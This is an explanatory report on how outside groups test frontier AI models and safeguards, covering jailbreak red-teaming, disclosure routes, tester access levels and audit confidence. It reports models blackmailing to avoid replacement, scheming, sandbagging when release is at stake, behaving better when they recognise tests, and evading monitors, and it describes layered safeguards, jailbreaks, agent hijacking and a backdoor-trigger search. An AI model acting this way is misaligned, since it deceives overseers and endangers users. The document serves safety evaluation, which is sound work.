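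The main question was whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to doing the work competently. OpenAI used the answers in both launch decisions but did not include the scores in its account of the method. Specialists are better than a multiple-choice test at noticing when a plausible plan would fail. But they had to imagine being novices, and might overlook how much a beginner would struggle with techniques they find easy. An uplift study with real novices would test this directly, but it would cost more.

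Expert probing of this kind is one of three forms of outside work that OpenAI uses. Another is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation applies its own methods, as METR did. For GPT-5, these evaluations covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Groups testing biology and hacking tried the model both with and without safeguards.

In a methodology review, outsiders examine the company's own tests. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. A malicious user could train such a model further, so OpenAI did that itself to find out how dangerous the model could become. Few outside groups have the computing power to repeat this work, so reviewers instead spent several weeks studying the method and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. Reviewers can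 catch a badly designed experiment this way, but they have to trust that the company ran it as described.

### Testing for misaligned behaviour

Anthropic researchers developed a well-known test for misaligned behaviour in which a model manages a fictional company's email. The test shows the model that the company will replace it or change its goals, and gives it a way to prevent this, such as blackmail.

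Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives results for 234 versions of this test. The Muse Spark model took a harmful action in 47.7 percent of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 51 percent, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Critics consider such scenarios too contrived to reveal much about real use. Lynch, a researcher on the original study, told Transformer in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the designers had removed the model's other options until the harmful action was the best way to achieve its goal, but that the model could always accept being replaced. This is a fair defence of the test as a search for possible failures, but 47.7 percent is still not an estimate of how often Muse Spark would blackmail a real employer.

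Apollo Research specialises in tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer does not want. It usually compares a new model with earlier ones. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied by May 2025. In July 2026, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This does not establish that GPT-5.6 Sol is safe, because the comparison models may be unsafe too.

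Outside tests can also find problems that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse in a hacking exercise. AISI's tests can miss problems too. AISI has warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage its developer's work only when confident of success, which a short test might never reveal.

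In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. As a result, they made few false statements but were less useful.

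A competitor has the expertise to test a model and little reason to be lenient. But each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models, so a difference in scores might come from the tests rather than the models. The models were also already on sale, so the exercise could not delay their launch.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good results may be weak evidence of how it will treat customers. Test environments often contain plenty of clues that a model can use to recognise them. In April 2026, AISI reported on an AI agent it had placed in a sandbox. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

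Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had observed. In its reasoning, Muse Spark often called scenarios "alignment tests", named Apollo, and explained that it was choosing the safe action because this was a safety evaluation. Apollo's published summary gives no figure, but Meta measured the rate in its own alignment tests. On average, 10.9 percent of samples showed some suspicion of a test, and 3.9 percent showed clear recognition. The average rate of suspicion was 17.6 percent on public benchmarks and 1 percent on tests that Meta had kept private. This difference may be because Muse Spark's training data included information about the public tests, or because the private tests are more realistic.

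Meta then compared samples in which the model voiced suspicion with samples in which it did not, and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 evaluations. In a test of whether the model admits that a question has no answer, it correctly did so 82 percent of the time when suspicious and 57 percent when not. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because an obvious trick question is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to answer. Experiments that change a model's awareness give better evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo, reports in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers reduced their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it.

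A model that recognises a test of its abilities can also distort the results by doing badly on purpose. When Apollo told Muse Spark that its scores would affect its release, the model underperformed at a rate of 32 percent, even though Apollo had not given it a goal to protect. In Meta's tests of chemical and biological knowledge, scores dropped by only about 4 percentage points on average, even under the strongest pressure. Without such pressure, suspicion appeared in at most 2.1 percent of samples from any of these tests. Meta therefore concluded that test recognition had not affected its launch decision.

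In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model answered almost every question correctly even when high scores might block its release, so it did not appear to be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of test awareness in 52 percent of those samples, and in none of the control samples. The model may have answered honestly because it realised that Apollo was testing its honesty, which makes the result harder to interpret.

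Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In Apollo's preliminary tests, the model showed no severe misalignment but a great deal of explicit awareness that it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

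All these rates depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they miss cases where it recognises a test without writing that it does. Researchers can look for signs of such cases in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that this method found signs of unwritten test awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview.

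Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI deliberately pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has not reported Astra doing this unprompted, but an outside evaluator who can read only the answers and the reasoning might not notice if it did.

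## How do outsiders test safeguards and products for weaknesses?

Outside testers try to get a finished AI system to give harmful help despite its safeguards. They also look for flaws in the product built around the model that would let a third party make the system act against its user.

### The layers a tester faces

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a typical set of defences. Someone who asks GPT-5.6 Sol for help with breaking into a company's network has to get past several of them:

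1. **Trained refusal.** OpenAI has trained the model to decline such requests.
2. **Activation classifiers.** These small programs watch the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check has decided whether it is harmful.
3. **Input and output filters.** A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking, biology or chemistry. It passes them to a slower AI model, which compares the request and the answer with OpenAI's policy and can block the answer.
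4. **Account monitoring.** Other systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account.
5. **Identity checks.** Security professionals and biology researchers who prove who they are can get help that OpenAI refuses to everyone else.

No single layer of safeguards is reliable on its own. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the filters caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases but only 80.6 percent of the hacking cases.

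Stricter safeguards also block more legitimate work, because a request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. A test that counts only successful attacks would miss this and give a perfect score to a filter that blocked everything. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. OpenAI's figures suggest a similar trade-off in trained refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9 percent of harmless questions about advanced biology, up from 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5, but its rate of safe responses to severe requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 percent.

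### Designing a safeguard test

Testers and the company first agree on rules of engagement, which cover what the testers may attack, what access they get and whom they tell. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the terms for UK AISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 against biological misuse. AISI could use prototypes of the safeguards and helpful-only models, see OpenAI's internal policy, and read the filtering model's reasoning. OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts. Real attackers would have none of these advantages, so they would probably take much longer to find the flaws that testers could find.

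Testers next need a set of harmful requests and a marking guide for deciding which answers count as dangerous. The set must be broad enough to show whether a jailbreak is universal. OpenAI often supplies the requests, which keeps the test focused on what its policy forbids, but testers may miss dangerous requests that the policy doesn't cover.

The testers also need time. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month, and OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. AISI records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This time is more informative than a pass or fail result, because a system that resists for ten minutes and one that resists for a week would both fail.

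A success criterion defines in advance what counts as a break. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. A stricter criterion also requires that the model still work well after the jailbreak. OpenAI tested this with CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0 percent of the tasks under the best jailbreak from the automated search and 83.6 percent without it, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10 percent. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the attacker solved none with the same attack.

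Testers report what they found, the company fixes it, and the testers attack again. AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May to August 2025, meeting about once a week. AISI's dozen or more reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, enforce its policies differently and retrain some filters. Some flaws were gaps in the set-up that let harmful material in or out without any filter checking it. The retest shows whether the fix works, and it should use the version customers will get.

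Even a well-run test isn't enough for a company to decide whether to launch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) notes that developers lack a systematic way to turn red-teaming results into estimates of risk. It builds on evaluation principles that AISI published in February 2025 and proposes a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk below a stated level. To make that argument, the company has to state how many hours of expert effort would be enough, and why.

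### The GPT-5.5 jailbreak and the missing retest

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The model's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which had been withheld, but OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to everyone and relied on the safeguards to limit the riskiest help to vetted users.

AISI tested those safeguards before the launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps. Finding it took six hours of expert work. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had what OpenAI calls a configuration issue, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that verification.

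OpenAI had some other evidence that the final safeguards worked. The launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that outside red teams had found in separate campaigns and OpenAI had verified. But OpenAI already knew about those attacks, so the result does not show how long AISI's experts would have needed to find a new jailbreak.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepted that the new safeguards might be strong and that account monitoring gave further protection. The criticism is fair. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the failed retest, and the cause may have been an ordinary mistake. But the first attack had taken only six hours, so a second attempt would probably not have delayed the launch for long. The arrangement was voluntary and did not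 require OpenAI to wait.

AISI completed several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, which was released in July, and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, including the retests, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI launched the model and promised to keep testing. It argues that broad access is still worthwhile because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

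### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent browses the web and acts on a user's behalf, sometimes on sites where the user is logged in, so an attacker could try to use the agent against the user. In July 2025, a team from CAISI looked for ways to do this. The team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product.

CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's agent. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on other websites the user was logged into. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The full attack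 worked about half the time.

OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about the attacks. Its account does not mention a retest. A 50 percent success rate would have been serious, since an attacker could have tried the same attack on many users.

The case supports using teams with mixed skills. Specialists in ordinary software security might have dismissed the two flaws, as CAISI nearly did, and AI specialists might have hijacked the agent without knowing about the flaws that made hijacking so damaging. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

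### Bounties and public competitions

A bug bounty pays people outside the company for flaws they report. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, open from April to June 2026, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of its biosafety questions. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It may also pay smaller amounts for partial success. Anthropic has a similar private bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

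Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported such programmes since 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their view that bounties could help with AI safeguards much as flaw reporting helps with ordinary software. A bounty pays for results rather than time, and it can reach people the company might not have thought to hire. But it covers only what the company puts in scope. OpenAI's spring programme, for example, covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of its coding tool.

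Public competitions involve more people and let them attack several companies' models under the same rules. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a contest run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against each model.

Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the most capable models were not consistently the safest. Attacks that worked on the better-defended models also tended to work on the less-defended ones, but rarely the other way round. A company with weak defences is therefore exposed to attacks developed against its competitors. Buyers could use such results to choose an agent, which is hard to do with the companies' own tests because each company uses different ones.

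### Testers whom nobody invited

Outsiders find many flaws through testing that developers did not request. Companies' terms of use often forbid such testing, so a researcher who tests a safeguard may lose their account or face legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour (a promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research) and a technical one (protection from account suspension).

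More than two years later, companies have only partly met this request. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that testing for harmful answers still breaks developers' usage policies, and that existing legal protections may not apply because many security programmes exclude jailbreaks. The routes they describe for reporting jailbreaks differ widely as of August 2026.

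| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | OpenAI must accept the applicant; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic | Private bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Anthropic must accept the applicant; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Open programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement; the finder may publish once the timing is agreed, and may tell other companies |
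| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No guarantee of action; the security programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | The bounty programme excludes problems with the model |
| Meta | No dedicated route | The security programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak and evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Even if that is true of jailbreaks in general, a company can still read a report and block the method it describes.

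Smaller companies are often no better prepared. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 percent mentioned risks specific to AI.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the private bounties require silence with no end date. The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others. The researchers would keep the harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let the finder notify governments and other affected companies at once and describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

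They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, alert every affected company and publish how long repairs took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, though its success depends on whether the companies respond to them.

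Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he stands to benefit if testers get better access. But he says that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to fix them. An unknown researcher is unlikely to be treated better. But a clearinghouse would be a target for theft, because it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models.

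### How serious is a jailbreak?

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows what can happen when companies and officials have no common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past its safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

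According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code. CNAS (2026) reported that the severity was still disputed and that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

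Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale for hacking jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic describes four scores that determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of target or task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

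If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it scores zero and is not assessed further. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak in that report would also score zero or close to it.

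Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one but not lower it, which is a sensible protection against companies playing down a finding. But the company still assigns the four scores, and the scale would be more credible if they came from someone who isn't selling a product.

### Does red-teaming only patch known attacks?

Critics of red-teaming object that each fix stops one attack and leaves countless others, and there is good evidence for this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In the GPT-5.6 tests, too, AISI kept finding more attacks as OpenAI blocked the ones testers reported.

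A safeguard can be worth having even if experts can break it, as long as breaking it takes much more work than before. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Its experts broke the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later system's safeguards took them more than seven hours and a new kind of attack. The comparison involves only two systems, so some of the difference may reflect how much each developer invested rather than general progress.

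Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For hacking, AISI needed six hours with GPT-5.5 and often only hours with GPT-5.6. These tests don't show a clear rise in the effort required, though AISI's detailed access to the later safeguards may have sped up its work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

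The gains came from the filters, training and monitoring that companies added, not from more intelligent models. In data from an earlier public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Testers' reports can improve a whole layer of defence, which weakens the objection. OpenAI, for instance, used a set of AISI's jailbreaks to strengthen its monitoring system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

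The more effort a jailbreak takes to develop, the more chances account monitoring has to detect it. By the end of the 2025 tests on biological misuse, AISI's experts needed sophisticated techniques to develop a universal attack and set off many warnings in the process. An ordinary user who did the same would probably lose their account before finishing. Monitoring is weaker protection against someone who uses many accounts or gets a finished jailbreak from someone else.

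Hours of expert work may also become a poor measure of the resources an attacker needs. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can replace experts with computing time, testers will also need to report how much an automated attack costs and how many warnings it sets off before it succeeds.

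## How much access do outside testers need, and what can their results show?

The access a tester needs depends on what they want to show. Anyone with an account can prove that a model does something dangerous, because one example is enough. Testing can't prove that a model will never do something dangerous, and testers usually need more access than customers have to show even that it's unlikely.

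### What testers can find with each kind of access

Suppose an intruder plants a backdoor in a model by tampering with its training data, without the company's knowledge. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a certain input triggers. In this case, the finished model refuses to write code for cyberattacks unless the request includes a particular eight-character reference number.

A tester with black-box access can send prompts and read the model's answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. If the model writes attack code only when a prompt contains a particular reference number of eight letters and digits, the tester will almost certainly never guess it, because there are about 2.8 trillion possibilities. The tester could send thousands of requests for attack code, see the model refuse them all, and honestly report that its refusals work. Black-box testing is much better at finding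 flaws that appear across many prompts, such as a refusal that fails whenever someone rephrases the question.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies tests of helpful-only models, and of models with their filters off, as black-box access, because the tester still sees only outputs. To find the backdoor, the tester needs the version that customers will get. These other versions would be useless for that, since a helpful-only model writes attack code with or without the reference number.

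Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model. This might include activations (the numbers that pass between parts of the network as it works) or log-probabilities (which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next word). If the model complies with a certain prompt once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester would probably need thousands of tries to notice, while a grey-box tester may see from a single query that the probability isn't zero.

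This could expose the backdoor if a nearly correct reference number made the model slightly more likely to comply. The tester could change one character at a time and keep each change that raised the probability of compliance. With 36 options for each of eight positions, the search would take at most 288 queries instead of trillions. But it would fail if the backdoor responds only to the exact number, because partly correct guesses wouldn't raise the probability.

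White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights and gradients. A tester can use the gradients to calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and a computer can then search for inputs that get past the model's refusals. The tester can also compare the model with an earlier checkpoint to see what a round of training changed. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that testers who can see a model's internal state get more robust results than those who can only query it. White-box testers could still miss a well-made backdoor, because nobody has a reliable method for finding one.

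The definitions of these labels vary. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning, which means training the model further, as white-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but classifies fine-tuning as grey-box. A company that reports giving testers grey-box access should therefore list what the testers could do.

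### Documents, staff and time

Testers might find the backdoor fastest by reading company records and talking to staff, without using the model. Training records could show that one batch of data came from a vendor nobody had checked, and an engineer might remember seeing strange reference numbers in it. Documents also help testers interpret ordinary results. For example, a low score on a company's hacking test means little unless the tester knows whether the company first tried to improve the model's performance.

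Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from model access. Their three access levels combine model access with information but leave out time. They proposed the levels partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
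|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a launch decision that depends on the results |

Under this scheme, a company has to know roughly how dangerous a model is before it can choose the level of access, but outside tests are one of the ways it finds out. A minor update could also contain the backdoor. It would be safer to start at a higher level and reduce access once the results justify it.

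Testers need time because tests often go wrong at first. A tester with a month can design new tasks, notice that one is broken, and run it again, while one with four days mostly has to use existing tests and accept the results. Evaluators sometimes get more than 20 working days, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### What developers gave testers in 2025

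The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared how eight developers arranged outside testing of their 2025 models. Much of the information came from the companies' own answers to a survey. Below, the first entry on time is from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access given | Limits on queries |
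|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 7 days for AISI and Apollo | Pre-release snapshots; depth not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 15 to 21 days | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 to 35 days | Black-box, filters off | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| xAI, Grok-4 | More than 35 days | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Higher than for customers, but capped |
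| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | None |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned | – | – |

None of the five developers that described outside testing reported giving anyone the weights or gradients, so even the most extensive access on this list was black-box by the definitions above.

xAI looks best on time, but it did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them what they did with five weeks. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators either. OpenAI named nine outside groups and gave them both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. However, outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after OpenAI's own staff were already using it widely. By then, testers could no longer warn the company about dangers in internal use before that use began.

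Most of the five developers said they did not keep testers' prompts and the model's answers, or would agree not to if asked. This protects the tests, because a developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials, drawn at random from the situations the model will meet in use, and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

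(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 300 trials. In a million uses, it would fail about 10,000 times. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test cannot distinguish between those cases. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence.

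| Clean independent trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on the failure. It might be acceptable if the failure is a clumsy answer, but not if the model deletes a customer's database.

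Query caps make the lower rows of the table hard to reach. A tester who can send 10,000 requests a day for 20 days can ask 200,000 single questions, enough to bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to about 15 per million. But if an AI agent needs 500 requests to work through one long task, the same allowance covers only 400 attempts, and the upper limit rises to 0.75 percent.

The trials are also rarely independent. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent results. If none of these is a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is 9.5 percent, even though the testers can truthfully report 300 trials. Readers therefore need to know the number of different scenarios as well as the total number of trials.

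The calculation does not apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs. In the backdoor example, ordinary customers could send a billion requests without including the right reference number, and the observed failure rate would be zero, but the intruder knows the number and would succeed every time. Even an attacker with no inside knowledge can try thousands of prompts, keep the one that works and pass it to others. Random trials measure how often the model fails by chance, which is almost no guide to how often it fails when someone is trying to make it fail. The hours of expert work that AISI records are a better measure of safeguards.

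A misaligned model could cause a similar problem without any attacker. If it can recognise tests and misbehaves only when it sees a real opportunity, the trials are not a random sample of the situations that matter.

### The security cost of access

Deeper access helps testers but could also help thieves, including anyone who steals a tester's login. To map these risks, Hurel and colleagues at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers. Google, which has a direct interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

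Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack easier but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the researchers gave no rating.

| What the tester can use | Theft of the model | Learning how to rebuild it | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
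|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Model internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

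Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because a dishonest tester could use them for distillation. Access that lets testers change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind overall. The training data might be the best place to find a backdoor, but it is also one of the best sources for someone who wants to copy the company's methods.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues describe as indicative, and some of the attacks are still hypothetical. The row for read-only access also combines two kinds of access that a company can separate. A tester who holds a copy of the weights can lose it, whereas one who asks the company's servers to calculate gradients may never receive the weights. The second arrangement, which Charnock and colleagues call structured access, greatly reduces the risk of theft as long as the permitted functions don't leak the weights piece by piece.

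### How to give access securely

Most of the remedies are familiar from other industries. Hurel and colleagues recommend "no-export environments", where testers can work with sensitive material but cannot take it out, along with logs of each session and logins that expire automatically. They also want evaluators to pass a security assessment before they get access. This is sensible, because a developer gains little by protecting its model carefully if a small non-profit stores the same material on a poorly secured laptop.

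Charnock and colleagues suggest that auditors read documents in a reading room on the company's premises, with escorts for visitors and a ban on connecting outside devices to wireless networks. Such a room, sometimes called a clean room, lets an auditor draw a conclusion from a training record without taking the record away. But auditors also need to take notes and use their own tools, and if the company controls both, it may learn what they are looking for.

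OpenAI used several of these measures in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that stayed in the building. Their access was far deeper than any in the 2025 survey, but only two people had it, for three weeks.

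The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because evaluators can remember what they read on a locked-down laptop, and some algorithmic insights are short enough to pass on in conversation. METR's website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with. An honest evaluator could give away one company's insight just by asking the next company a well-informed question.

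Besides confidentiality agreements, Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. An evaluator could go further and assign separate staff to each company. But this would waste some of the evaluator's expertise, since someone who has seen how three companies monitor their agents is more likely to notice what is missing at a fourth.

Technical methods might eventually reduce the need for trust between developers and testers. A secure enclave, for example, could let a tester analyze the weights without seeing them, and without the developer seeing the test. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large models. For now, giving access securely mostly takes staff time, which developers often lack just before a launch. Agreeing on standard terms in advance and appointing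 one employee to handle testers' requests would help.

### AI Assurance Levels

Access levels describe what testers received. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), for how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the audit requires | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | Yes, as the best of current practice |
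| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Whether safety and security claims hold up across the company, with moderate confidence | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Examination of the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions left unchecked | The same with high confidence, though without ruling out serious deception | No |
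| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

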